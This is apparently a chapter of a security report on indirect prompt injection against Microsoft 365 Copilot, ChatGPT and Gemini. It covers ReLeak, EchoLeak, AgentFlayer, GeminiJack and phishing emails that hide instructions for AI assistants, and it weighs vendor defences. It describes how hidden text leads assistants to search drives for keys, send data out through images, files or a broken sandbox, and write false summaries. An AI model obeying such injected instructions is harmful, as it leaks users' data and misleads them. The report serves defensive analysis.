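In the first chain, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside address. Data left in a similar way in EchoLeak and in SearchLeak, a flaw from June 2026. SearchLeak worked only if the victim clicked a link, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*.

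The second chain used files that Copilot generated. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, and Microsoft's servers then process the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, that processing sent confidential information to an outside server one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). Closing the window after noticing something odd in Copilot's answer would not have stopped it.

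The third chain used the code interpreter, a tool that lets Copilot write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

| Flaw | Identifier | Way out | Severity score | Reported | Fixed |
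|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Images | 9.3 | January 2025 | By June 2025 |
| ReLeak, images | CVE-2026-124115 | Images | Not yet public | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | CVE-2026-124132 | Generated files | Not yet public | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | CVE-2026-78501 | Code interpreter | 8.6 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

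Cato sent its three reports to Microsoft between the two dates in the table, so the code interpreter fix took between four and seven weeks, clearly less time than the EchoLeak fix. The other two fixes took about 12 to 16 weeks and may not have been faster than EchoLeak's. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. After a review, Microsoft raised the score for the code interpreter flaw from 7.4 to 8.6.

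When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but it can't see most of what happens inside other companies' Copilot accounts. In the chain that used generated files, the data left from Microsoft's servers, so a company watching only its employees' computers would have been unlikely to notice.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next round of tests. A defence that stops most attempts protects less well against an attacker who can automate them, since only one has to succeed. However, an attacker who sends real emails faces limits that a researcher with a test account does not, including the risk of alerting the victim.

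### Why new abilities add exits

Faisal (2026) writes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave. This is true of generated files and the code interpreter, but images had been a way out since at least EchoLeak. Data could leave through images again in 2026 because Microsoft had closed one image route and left another open.

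Data can leave wherever Copilot's output can cause software to contact an outside address. When Copilot only wrote text, developers had to consider what would happen when the employee's screen displayed that text. Once it could write files, they also had to consider every service that later handles a file, such as those that store it or prepare it for viewing. Many of those services were built long before Copilot, for documents that employees wrote themselves, so their developers had little reason to consider what would happen if a stranger had partly dictated a document's contents.

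Code is harder still, because a program can do anything its environment allows. Developers can't list every program a model might write, so they rely on the sandbox. This is sensible because a sandbox can block network access regardless of what the program does, but relying on it makes a single fault in the sandbox very serious.

The difficulty also grows with the number of exits. For illustration, suppose an assistant has ten exits, and its developers have an independent 95% chance of closing each one properly. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one remains open, compared with 14% for three exits. Careful work on every feature can therefore still leave a product with an open exit.

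Every chain begins the same way, when Copilot retrieves an email and places it in the context. Adding a code interpreter gives the email's sender more features to exploit but doesn't change this first step. A defence that kept untrusted email out of the context would therefore have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains at the same point, including the ones that used exits nobody had thought of. Exposure to untrusted content is the part of Willison's lethal trifecta that Copilot's designers could most easily remove in one place, though removing it would make Copilot considerably less useful.

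### "Too little progress"

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products to companies that use AI, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's built-in protection. However, Microsoft accepted the reports and fixed the flaws, so Cato's evidence doesn't depend on its motives.

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) described several layers of defence: stronger standing instructions for the model, a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart, and classifiers to detect attacks. Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot lists four protections, which varied in how well they worked against ReLeak.

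The first is the injection classifiers, which Microsoft says detect and block attacks at several points. According to Faisal, they failed to block any of the three chains. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers have improved since 2025, because Cato was looking for attacks that worked and published the ones it found. To measure progress, we would need to know how many attempts failed in each year, which Faisal's and Antipov's accounts don't include. Microsoft's documentation has no detection rate either.

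Microsoft also requires a person to start or approve any action that could "alter or egress content", such as sending an email. As written, this rule covers all three chains, because each moved content out of the company, but no approval prompt stopped them. The likely reason, which Miggo's calendar attack also exposed in Gemini, is that developers can attach a prompt to an action they recognise as sending something, but showing an image or saving a file doesn't look like sending.

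Microsoft's third protection is to remove "unnecessary data egress mechanisms", and this is where Cato's verdict has its best support. Data left through images in EchoLeak and again more than a year later. Microsoft may well have decided that images are necessary, since people want charts and pictures in their answers, but after EchoLeak it had good reason to check every service that could load them. The routes out through files and code are more forgivable because they came with newer features, although Microsoft had specifically guaranteed that the sandbox had no network access.

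Finally, Microsoft points out that an attacker can reach only what the user can reach. This held in every case, but it was also true of EchoLeak, so it isn't progress. It also protects least when the user has access to the most sensitive data, such as a chief executive whose account may have access to merger plans, salaries and board papers.

Microsoft did add two defences in mid-2026, both aimed at the point where an attack enters. One is in Defender for Office 365, a mail security service, which now classes any email it detects as containing a prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it automatically. The protection is on by default for eligible customers. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, explains that this stops the message before it reaches the mailbox, but that only customers with the service's more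 expensive Plan 2 have it. Like the classifiers inside Copilot, it works only if it recognises the attack.

The other new defence lets administrators keep all outside email away from Copilot, so it doesn't have to recognise which messages are malicious. It is the best evidence against Cato's verdict, but Microsoft leaves it off by default and hasn't finished releasing it. Cato's assessment seems right for a company that has kept the default settings: in the summer of 2026, an outside email could still reach Copilot's context, and the defences beyond that point could still fail.

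### Keeping outside mail out of Copilot

Administrators can set up the block in Purview, Microsoft's product for data protection rules, by creating a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing email received from external users. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policy compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the organisation's registered domains. The policy doesn't inspect the body of the message.

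If the domain is not on that list, Copilot does not search the message for grounding material, summarize it or cite it. The message still arrives in the inbox, where the employee can read it. The policy may take up to four hours to take effect. According to Microsoft's roadmap entry, the control also applies to agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot.

This approach has a large advantage over a classifier because it doesn't use the body of the message, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the email. If the check on the sender's domain works properly, the outsider's instructions never reach the model, so it doesn't matter how well the model resists them.

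Microsoft has taken a long time to give administrators control over which emails Copilot can summarise. *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (Ferreira, 2025) reproduces a roadmap entry from April 2025, after Aim had privately reported EchoLeak but before its publication. In the entry, Microsoft promised this control, with "deterministic protection" against attacks from unfamiliar domains, and gave June 2025 as the release date. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever released it in that form. A year later, according to Microsoft's documentation, administrators could use a Copilot policy to exclude only emails that were sent on or after 1 January 2025 and carried a chosen sensitivity label, such as "Confidential".

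The present control entered public preview in June 2026, so customers can use it while Microsoft is still developing it. Microsoft's roadmap first listed general availability for July. Microsoft then moved the date to January 2027, and on 6 November 2026 postponed it again to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026), two years after the release date for the control it first announced. When January was still the target, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros guessed in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) that Microsoft wanted time to measure how well the control worked and fix some minor problems.

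By default, Copilot returns emails from external senders when a user asks for them, as Asböck shows in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. Companies can already restrict this with a preview feature, but many administrators avoid preview features, and others won't know that this one exists.

Microsoft describes the control only for email, so it does not address calendar invitations or files that outsiders share. It also distinguishes senders only by whether they are inside the organisation, so it does not help against a dangerous internal message, such as one sent from a colleague's hijacked account.

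### What the block costs

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the control with a message from Google about payments. With the policy on, Copilot could not find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The block also applied to emails that had arrived before the administrator created the policy. This is good for security, since old messages can carry instructions too, but Copilot may give a different answer to a question an employee has asked before.

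Microsoft says that users see a notice when a policy has excluded some content, and Asböck's walk-through shows one. Without the notice, an employee who asked for all the objections to a contract might mistake a list of colleagues' objections for the complete answer. Even with the notice, the employee has to find the other side's objections by hand.

How much a company loses from the block depends on its work. An engineer who mostly asks Copilot about internal designs may hardly notice it, but a salesperson whose most important emails come from customers loses much of the reason to connect Copilot to the mailbox. The rule applies to long-standing customers as well as strangers, and the conditions in Microsoft's documentation include no exception for trusted partners. Even mail from sister companies that Microsoft's software links as a multi-tenant organisation is excluded, unless they share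 the same registered domains.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives, by using an administrative unit, which is a way of grouping accounts. Microsoft states in its documentation that policies for Copilot don't support these units. Asböck describes choosing which users the policy covers, so an administrator should still be able to limit it to certain people. The block makes sense for an executive whose account opens the most sensitive files, but limiting it this way leaves everyone else exposed, and someone who works as an assistant in the finance department may have access to nearly as much.

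With the block in place, an employee can still open a partner's long email, decide that it looks genuine and paste the text into Copilot for a summary. This puts outside text back into the context, and a person can misjudge an email, but the employee has at least seen the message and chosen it. They have to do this one email at a time, though, and someone with two hundred unread messages probably wanted Copilot in order to avoid that work.

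## Files shared by strangers and read by ChatGPT and Gemini

A shared file can enter an assistant's context before anyone in the company has opened it, unlike an email that an employee pastes into Copilot. Even someone who has opened the file may have missed part of its contents. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated the first problem with Google's Gemini Enterprise and the second with ChatGPT.

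### How an outside file gets into a drive

A file that a stranger shares directly with someone's email address appears in that person's "Shared with me" list in Google Drive. According to Google's *Find files shared with you in Drive*, a file shared by link appears there only after the recipient has opened it.

Gemini can also read such a file. Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data* says it has the same access as the user, including to Drive files that others have shared with them. Google mentions no exception for files the user has never opened. The user may not need to open links either. Drive can show an AI Overview, a written answer above the search results. Google's *Search & retrieve your files in Drive with Gemini* lists attachments and links in Gmail, Chat and Calendar among the overview's possible sources. Users can switch off each of these sources, but they can't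 exclude files by who shared them.

In April, Google (2026) made Ask Gemini in Drive generally available, which lets users ask questions about their files in a chat. On phones, a new conversation searches Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default but not the web, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*. These defaults treat everything in the drive as the user's own, even though strangers may have written some of the files. Google is more careful with the files Gemini suggests as extra sources, which Gemini doesn't use until the user adds them.

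ChatGPT can search any file that the connected Google account can open, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync* describes a version that indexes the drive in advance, which takes a few hours to a few days, and then continuously picks up changes. When a user asks a question, ChatGPT may already have indexed a file they have never looked at.

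The user may not have to ask about files for Gemini to search them. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that casual questions to Gemini on personal accounts can trigger a search of Drive and Gmail if the user has connected them. Gemini sometimes retrieves nothing and sometimes puts the full text of a document into the context. O'Shei relies on tests that a pseudonymous developer published, so we don't know how often this happens. Nassi and colleagues point out that a file's name alone can carry instructions, so an assistant that only lists files is also exposed.

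### AgentFlayer and the uploaded document

The security company Zenity named a group of attacks on several assistants AgentFlayer. The targets included Microsoft Copilot, according to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) gives 6 August 2025 as the date the attack on ChatGPT became public. Two months earlier, OpenAI had let business users connect ChatGPT to Google Drive, OneDrive, SharePoint and other storage services, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025).

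Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a user who had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT, uploaded a document from an untrusted source and asked for a summary. The document contained instructions hidden from human readers. ChatGPT followed them and searched the user's drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access other services. It then leaked the keys through an image in its answer, as happened with data in EchoLeak. Zenity says an attacker could have targeted any other connected service in the same way, including GitHub, SharePoint and OneDrive.

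OpenAI already knew that attackers could use images to send data out, so its software checked an image's address before loading it. This check stopped Zenity's first attempt but not a later one. Zenity's post gives no date for a fix.

Press accounts made the attack sound easier than it was. In Zenity's own account, the victim has to upload the document, but The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that an attacker only had to share it with the victim. Zenity calls the attack "0click" because the victim does nothing after the upload, but uploading the malicious document is itself an action, so the attack doesn't fit the usual definition of zero-click.

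Sharing the document only delivered it to the user, who then chose to upload it to ChatGPT. Requiring users to approve each outside file would not have helped, because this user had in effect approved it by uploading it. They could have read all the visible text beforehand and found nothing wrong.

The user had only approved a summary of one document, though, which doesn't require a search of the whole drive. OpenAI could have stopped the attack by cutting ChatGPT off from connected services while it worked on an uploaded file, or by having it ask the user before searching them. Either change would inconvenience someone who uploads a supplier's new contract to compare it with last year's, which is in their drive, but it seems reasonable to ask that person one question before searching the drive.

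OpenAI says ChatGPT may now ask for confirmation before it creates, changes, moves, shares or deletes a file. The attack only had to read files and display an answer, so it did none of those things.

### GeminiJack and the document a search finds

On 8 December 2025, the AI security company Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise (Google's AI tools for companies) and Vertex AI Search (a Google Cloud service for building search tools). An administrator chooses which of the company's sources Gemini Enterprise may search, and it can then draw on them for every question.

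SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes an attack in which an outsider shared a Google document containing hidden instructions with an employee. The attacker could share it without the employee being notified, and the employee never had to view it. When the employee asked Gemini Enterprise about a related subject, such as the company's budgets, the search returned the outsider's document along with the legitimate ones, and Gemini followed the hidden instructions while also answering the question. An email or calendar invitation would have worked as well.

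Through this one question, the attacker could obtain emails, calendar entries and documents from any connected source the employee was allowed to search. The attacker again extracted the data through an image. The attack required the document to match something an employee would ask about, but an attacker could guess a subject like budgets without inside knowledge.

Google advises Workspace users to be cautious with content from unknown senders, "like files in Drive". Someone deciding whether to upload a document to ChatGPT could follow that advice, but the employee in Noma's scenario couldn't, because the search retrieved a document they didn't know existed.

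Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 and Google confirmed receipt in August, while SecurityWeek dates the report to May. The two companies had resolved the flaw by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google confirmed the findings and the fix to SecurityWeek. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies the flaw as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

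Google changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise work with their indexing and retrieval systems. It also separated the two products, so they no longer share language-model workflows. Noma wrote that the fix "addresses the core issue" of Gemini confusing content with instructions. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know exactly what had changed.

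Noma can tell whether its own attack still works, but without those details it can't know that the core issue is gone. Google also had notice of this channel before GeminiJack. In September 2024, Martin and Yeung (2024), of the security company HiddenLayer, showed that outsiders could send documents and emails that distorted the answers of Gemini for Workspace.

Since then, Google has given Gemini Enterprise more ways to act on files. The permissions Google lists for its Drive connector include copying, sharing, updating and deleting files. Administrators choose which actions to enable, and they should be most careful with sharing, since a tool that can share a file with an outside address creates another way for data to leak.

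### What the older sharing controls do to an assistant

Before Drive had Gemini, Google designed its controls on unwanted files to spare people a nuisance. Some of these controls also stop an assistant from reading a file, but the most obvious one does not.

| Control | Who sets it | Effect for the person | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a file from "Shared with me" | User | The file leaves the list | Probably none, since Drive search may still find the file |
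| Blocking the file's owner | User | The owner's files disappear and the owner can't share more | Gemini should lose access, because it has only the user's access |
| Reporting a file as spam | User, or Google's classifier | The file moves to a spam folder for 30 days, then Google deletes it | Drive search no longer finds it, but Google doesn't mention Gemini |
| Barring download, copying and printing | File's owner | The user can still read the file | Gemini can't read it |
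| Leaving out files from other organisations | Administrator | The user can still open them in Drive | Gemini Enterprise doesn't search them |
| Limiting search to chosen folders | Administrator | None | Gemini Enterprise searches only those folders |

Most people who find an unwanted file in "Shared with me" will remove it. This takes the file off the list, but the user can still open it, and Google warns that it may still appear in search results. An assistant that relies on search could retrieve a file that its user believes they have thrown away. Google should either make removal apply to Gemini or tell users that it doesn't.

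Blocking is much more thorough. When Google introduced it in 2021, it said that a block also removes the blocked person's access to the user's files and applies in other Google services. However, users can't block anyone in their own organisation. A file's sharer and owner can also be different people, and Google gives separate instructions for blocking each, so the owner may still be able to share files with a user who blocks only the sharer.

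The spam folder is the closest thing Drive has to quarantine. Google (2023) promised that users would not find a spam file anywhere else in Drive. If Gemini uses the same search that users do, it shouldn't find the file either. But a file gets into the folder only if Google's classifier strongly suspects it or the user notices and reports it. The document in Noma's attack was about budgets and arrived without a notification, so neither was likely.

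Only a file's owner controls the one setting that reliably stops Gemini from reading that file. An owner sharing a confidential report with colleagues can bar downloading, copying and printing, which also stops Gemini from reading it. When an attacker shares a file, the attacker controls this setting and has good reason to leave the file readable.

The two administrator controls in the table come closest to a real barrier. Google's *Manage web app features* lets an administrator decide whether Gemini Enterprise searches documents from outside the organisation. As with Microsoft's block on external email, a company that leaves this search off doesn't depend on a classifier to recognise the attack, but its employees lose Gemini's help with every file a customer or supplier owns.

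Google also lets administrators restrict Gemini Enterprise to particular folders or shared drives, or exclude particular ones. Restricting it to permitted folders keeps out files that a stranger has merely shared with an employee, since those files aren't in any of the permitted folders. An exclusion list doesn't keep them out, because nobody can list a stranger's folder in advance. OpenAI similarly lets administrators choose which shared drives to include when they manage the sync for everyone, though all are included by default.

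If an assistant keeps its own index of a user's files, a file may stay in that index after the user blocks it or loses access. Google says Gemini Enterprise now queries Drive at search time and keeps no index, so a file that the user has just blocked should drop out of the next answer. ChatGPT's synced version does keep an index. OpenAI says it continuously syncs changes and additions, but it doesn't say how soon a file disappears from the index after the user loses access.

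Microsoft's limits on external sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive mostly govern which outsiders employees may invite to see or edit the company's files. A strict setting prevents leaks and stops outsiders from writing in company documents, but it doesn't filter files that other organisations send in. Companies can also connect Copilot to Google Drive, and Microsoft then keeps the access permissions set there. Those permissions don't protect against a file that a stranger has shared with an employee, because the employee is allowed to read it. Microsoft's connector does leave out comments and replies, which removes one place where outsiders can write text that Copilot might read.

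### A file has no single sender

Microsoft's block on external email works because a message has one sender and its text doesn't change after delivery, neither of which is true of files. Suppose a catering company shares its price list with Ben, who manages an office. He reads it, finds it useful and marks the caterer as a trusted sender.

The caterer still owns the document and can rewrite it in March, long after Ben approved it. ChatGPT's sync will pick up the new text automatically, and Gemini Enterprise will read the current version when someone asks about lunch. Ben's approval would be safe only if it applied to the version he read and lapsed whenever someone outside the company edited the file. But with a list that changes every week, he would soon be approving edits without reading them.

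Checking a file's content works better when the file may be edited, because the check can run when the assistant reads it. Google says that Gemini checks files for suspicious links and prompts before it processes a request that uses them. That check covers the March version as well as the original, but like other content checks, it can only catch attacks it recognises.

Ben could avoid later edits by making his own copy of the price list. But he would own the copy, so software that judges a file by its owner would treat the caterer's words as Ben's. Blocking the caterer wouldn't remove the copy, and Ben couldn't report it, because Google doesn't let people report files that they or members of their organisation own.

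A file's owner may not have written everything in it. If Ben starts a spreadsheet for the summer party and lets the caterer fill in the menu, the company owns the file but an outsider wrote part of it. Google's setting for documents from outside the organisation appears to depend on ownership, so it would probably let this spreadsheet through. Microsoft's connector can show users who last edited a file, but it would show Ben if he corrected a spelling mistake after the caterer had finished.

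Spreadsheets are a likely place for prompt injection because people routinely fill them with rows from many sources. On 1 June 2026, the AI security company PromptArmor warned that ChatGPT in Google Sheets exposed business data to prompt injection, according to Dalia (2026) in *ChatGPT in Google Fogli, il nuovo rischio per i dati aziendali*. An assistant working inside a sheet reads the cells together, and it can't tell from the owner's name who filled in each one.

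Anyone with editing rights to a shared Drive project can also add or remove the files Gemini uses as sources, according to Google's *Share your Gemini sources using Drive projects*. A careful team member may therefore get answers based on a document that a less careful colleague added. However, if someone attaches their emails to a project, Gemini doesn't use the contents to answer other members.

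When Ben shares the price list with his department, his colleagues also come to trust it because they know him, and a rule based on who shared the file would treat it as trusted too. But Ben has vouched only for the lunch prices, not for every instruction the document might contain. Forwarded email has a milder form of this problem. A rule that checks only the sender's domain would presumably treat a customer's message as internal once a colleague had forwarded it, but the customer can't change the forwarded text afterwards, whereas the caterer can still edit the price list. Zenity's researchers also warned about insiders, because an employee can alter any company document they have permission to edit.

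A safer rule would trust a file only as much as the least trusted person who has been able to edit it. The party spreadsheet would then count as outside text as soon as the caterer could edit it, whoever owned it or shared it. An assistant could still summarise it, but could not search the rest of the drive or send anything while reading it. This rule extends the remedy that David C passes on for email to everyone who can edit a document.

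The rule would cause problems for companies that work closely with outsiders. If one external accountant could edit the budget, all of it would be untrusted, including the pages the accountant never touched. The rule would also miss text that an employee had pasted in from elsewhere, because the editing history would show only the employee. To do better, software would have to record where each passage came from and keep that record when someone copied the text, as provenance labels are meant to do.

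## Hidden instructions found in real phishing email

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far, usually on accounts they controlled. Criminals have also begun sending phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, and several security companies have published examples. Reports on these emails often merge four claims that are not equally well supported. There is strong evidence that such emails exist, and they probably reach people's inboxes. The evidence that they change what an assistant writes or does comes from laboratory tests, and there is almost no public evidence that anyone has lost money or data as a result.

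### What security companies reported in 2026

On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email offered the recipient a password-protected attachment that would steal their login details or install malware. It also contained hidden text meant to make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that a recipient who had overlooked the email would go back and open it. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email was meant to add a false priority to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details.

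Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, observed a more specific attempt on 22 October. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's report on the campaign, dated 26 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails. They went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and contained a made-up earlier conversation and invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as the recipient's chief executive or co-founder.

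The invisible text in these emails was aimed at any assistant that could forward messages. It contained instructions to send the invoice to an address at the recipient's own company, apparently so that the people or software handling supplier payments would act on it. A ban on sending data outside the company would not have stopped this, because the invoice would have stayed inside. Forwarding would also have made the fraud more convincing, since a bill from the financial controller's mailbox looks as if the controller has approved it.

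The largest count comes from Microsoft, whose Defender service caught almost 10,000 attempts at prompt injection by email in four weeks, according to *Microsoft* (Touil, 2026), an article for the email trade site SMTPedia. In August, the security company Forcepoint had published a laboratory test in which hidden text made an assistant write a false summary of an email. Other outlets discussed the result, but the test involved no real victim or criminal.

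| Finding | Source of the evidence | Number of messages | Assistant targeted | Did an assistant obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda's phishing campaign | Analysis of real email | Not stated | Email summarisers; no product named | Not shown |
| Sublime's invoice fraud | Real email flagged by Sublime's software | Not stated | Assistants that can forward email; no product named | Not shown |
| Microsoft's count | Real email detected by Defender | Almost 10,000 in four weeks | Not known | Not shown |
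| Forcepoint's test | Laboratory experiment | Test emails only | One summariser without safeguards | Yes |

### What the counts measure

Ten thousand emails is a small share of the phishing Microsoft detects. According to Paubox, the company detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2.6 billion every four weeks. On those figures, Microsoft recognised a prompt injection in roughly one phishing email in 260,000.

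This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different months and the smaller one probably covers only customers with Defender's more expensive plan. But even if those customers received 1% of the phishing emails, the share would still be about one in 2,600. The count also doesn't show whether the attacks are increasing. Microsoft began previewing the detection in July and scheduled its general release for early September, so it has no comparable figure for the year before.

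Some of the 10,000 emails may have been aimed at security software rather than anyone's assistant. Many companies use AI to decide whether an incoming email is dangerous, and criminals try to mislead it. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that the hidden text they saw was most often meant to make security software judge a fraudulent email harmless. In both of their examples, the hidden text contained no instructions. They wrote that attempts to give an AI model orders made up less than 1% of cases, but they don't say what total they used. They called attacks on assistants that manage a mailbox "mostly proof of concept".

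A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool security tools still accounted for almost all the prompt injection Sublime saw in real email. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work".

Examples from 2025 have the same limitation. In July, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. In August, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described a phishing campaign whose hidden text may have been meant for security software. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the hidden text in a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September was clearly meant for such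 software.

Hidden text in an email is weak evidence of an attack on an assistant. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that hid text with a method best known from prompt injection research, but the senders used it to get past ordinary spam filters.

Sublime uses "indirect prompt injection" for text meant to mislead security software, and "direct prompt injection" for text that tries to make an assistant act. Most other researchers would call both indirect, because the instructions arrive in someone else's content. A reader could easily take Sublime's figures for indirect injection as measuring attacks on assistants, but they mostly concern attempts to mislead security software.

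Sublime gave attacks on assistants much more prominence in October than in May. On 21 October, the day before it observed the invoice campaign, it published an announcement about stopping prompt injection in email. Criminals may have changed their methods as more companies connected assistants to their mail, or Sublime may have found more of these attacks because it was looking harder for them. The published evidence isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

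### Who is counting

Barracuda, Sublime, Microsoft and Forcepoint all sell security products, and a frightening new attack helps them do so. This commercial interest is more likely to affect which examples they publish and how common they make them sound than whether the examples are real. Inventing a phishing campaign would be a foolish risk, because competitors could look for it in their own data. Sublime's statement from May deserves some extra weight because the company was playing down an attack it could have used to attract customers, although in the same article it promoted its defences against another kind of hidden text.

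Microsoft's position is more complicated because it sells both Defender and Copilot. A count of attacks that Defender caught advertises Defender and reassures Copilot customers. But Microsoft doesn't seem to regard prompt injection as a leading email threat. Its *Email threat landscape* (2026) highlights a sharp rise in phishing, the use of QR codes and messages that imitate familiar business services in its summary of July to September 2026, which doesn't mention prompt injection.

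The best source without a product to sell is the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* reports that the agency names phishing and business email compromise among the most common threats to small businesses. Business email compromise includes posing as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment, which the senders in Sublime's case were attempting. The agency tracks these frauds, but not how often the emails contain hidden text written for an AI assistant.

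### Whether the messages reach an assistant

The campaign Barracuda reported provides the best evidence that such emails can reach an inbox. The sample carried a trusted spam rating and came from a public-sector domain, and Mascellino reports that this helped it pass filters based on the sender's reputation. Barracuda didn't say how many copies arrived or whether any recipients used an assistant.

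Microsoft's figure counts only the emails that Defender recognised and quarantined, so it leaves out the ones Defender missed, which matter most here. If Defender caught 99% of attempts, about 100 would have got through in those four weeks, but if it caught half, about 10,000 would have. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer unless Microsoft tests Defender on a known number of attacks and publishes the result.

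Whether hidden instructions in a delivered email reach the model also depends on the assistant's software. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that this software first extracts the email's text and prepares it for the model, and that products do this differently. One product may discard text the reader can't see, while another passes it on. The same email could therefore be harmless to one employee and dangerous to a colleague who uses a different assistant.

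### What happened when companies tested assistants

Sublime tried its invoice email on several models. According to Trent, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report the message. None of these responses involved forwarding the invoice, which is what the criminals wanted. A model that repeats the hidden text may even help the user see that something is wrong.

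Trent also describes how an assistant could forward the invoice before anyone had looked at it. This scenario is hypothetical, though readers could mistake it for something Sublime observed. It is a reasonable account of the risk, especially for an assistant that can send email without asking.

Forcepoint's test went further because the assistant produced a false answer. The researchers gave a summariser both clean emails and emails with hidden instructions. They had decided in advance what would count as a successful attack, so they could not pick out any odd summary afterwards and call it a success. In the published example, the false summary gave different dates, put the invoice at more than five times the real amount, left out much of the email and contained no warning that someone had interfered.

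However, the summariser had no safeguards. Forcepoint's finding that an email can corrupt an unprotected tool's summary is useful to companies that build their own tools on a language model. Forcepoint didn't measure how often the attack would work against Copilot or Gemini, whose makers add filters and train their models to resist such instructions.

### How a false summary harms its reader

An assistant that can only summarise email can still be a security risk, because its summaries influence a user who can send messages, delete them and make payments.

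Suppose Carla pays the bills at a building firm and asks her AI assistant each morning what needs doing. Today's list has five items, and the last is to update the timber supplier's bank details before Friday's payment. If Carla had opened the email behind that item, she might have noticed an unfamiliar address or odd phrasing. But the summary presents the request in the same clear style as the four genuine tasks, on a list she asked for. She updates the details, and Friday's payment goes to a criminal.

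Carla would probably have been suspicious of a stranger's email, but she has come to rely on the morning list. Arntz quotes the software developer Apollo Raines as saying that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". Most summaries are accurate, so this trust is usually reasonable, but the attacker benefits from it.

An omission may be harder to catch than a false task. Carla can ring the supplier to check new bank details, but she has no reason to ring if the summary leaves out a genuine warning that someone is sending fake invoices in the supplier's name.

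Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to supplier details. This protects the firm only if the manager verifies the request outside the summary, for instance by calling a phone number already on file, rather than approving it because it was on Carla's list. Assistants could make the fraud easier to spot by showing the sender's address and a link to the original email beside each task, and by marking requests that came from outside the company.

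### Whether anyone has lost money

There is very little public evidence of actual losses. For the campaigns above, there are no reports of payments made or data stolen because an assistant followed hidden instructions, and the researchers who disclosed ReLeak knew of no real attack either.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Steve Wilson, one of the experts ReversingLabs asked about false summaries, said that people were discussing and selling such tools in underground communities. But he had not seen evidence that prompt injection had become "a routine, large-scale email attack technique". The sale of these tools is evidence that sellers expect to find buyers, but the buyers may not know whether the tools work.

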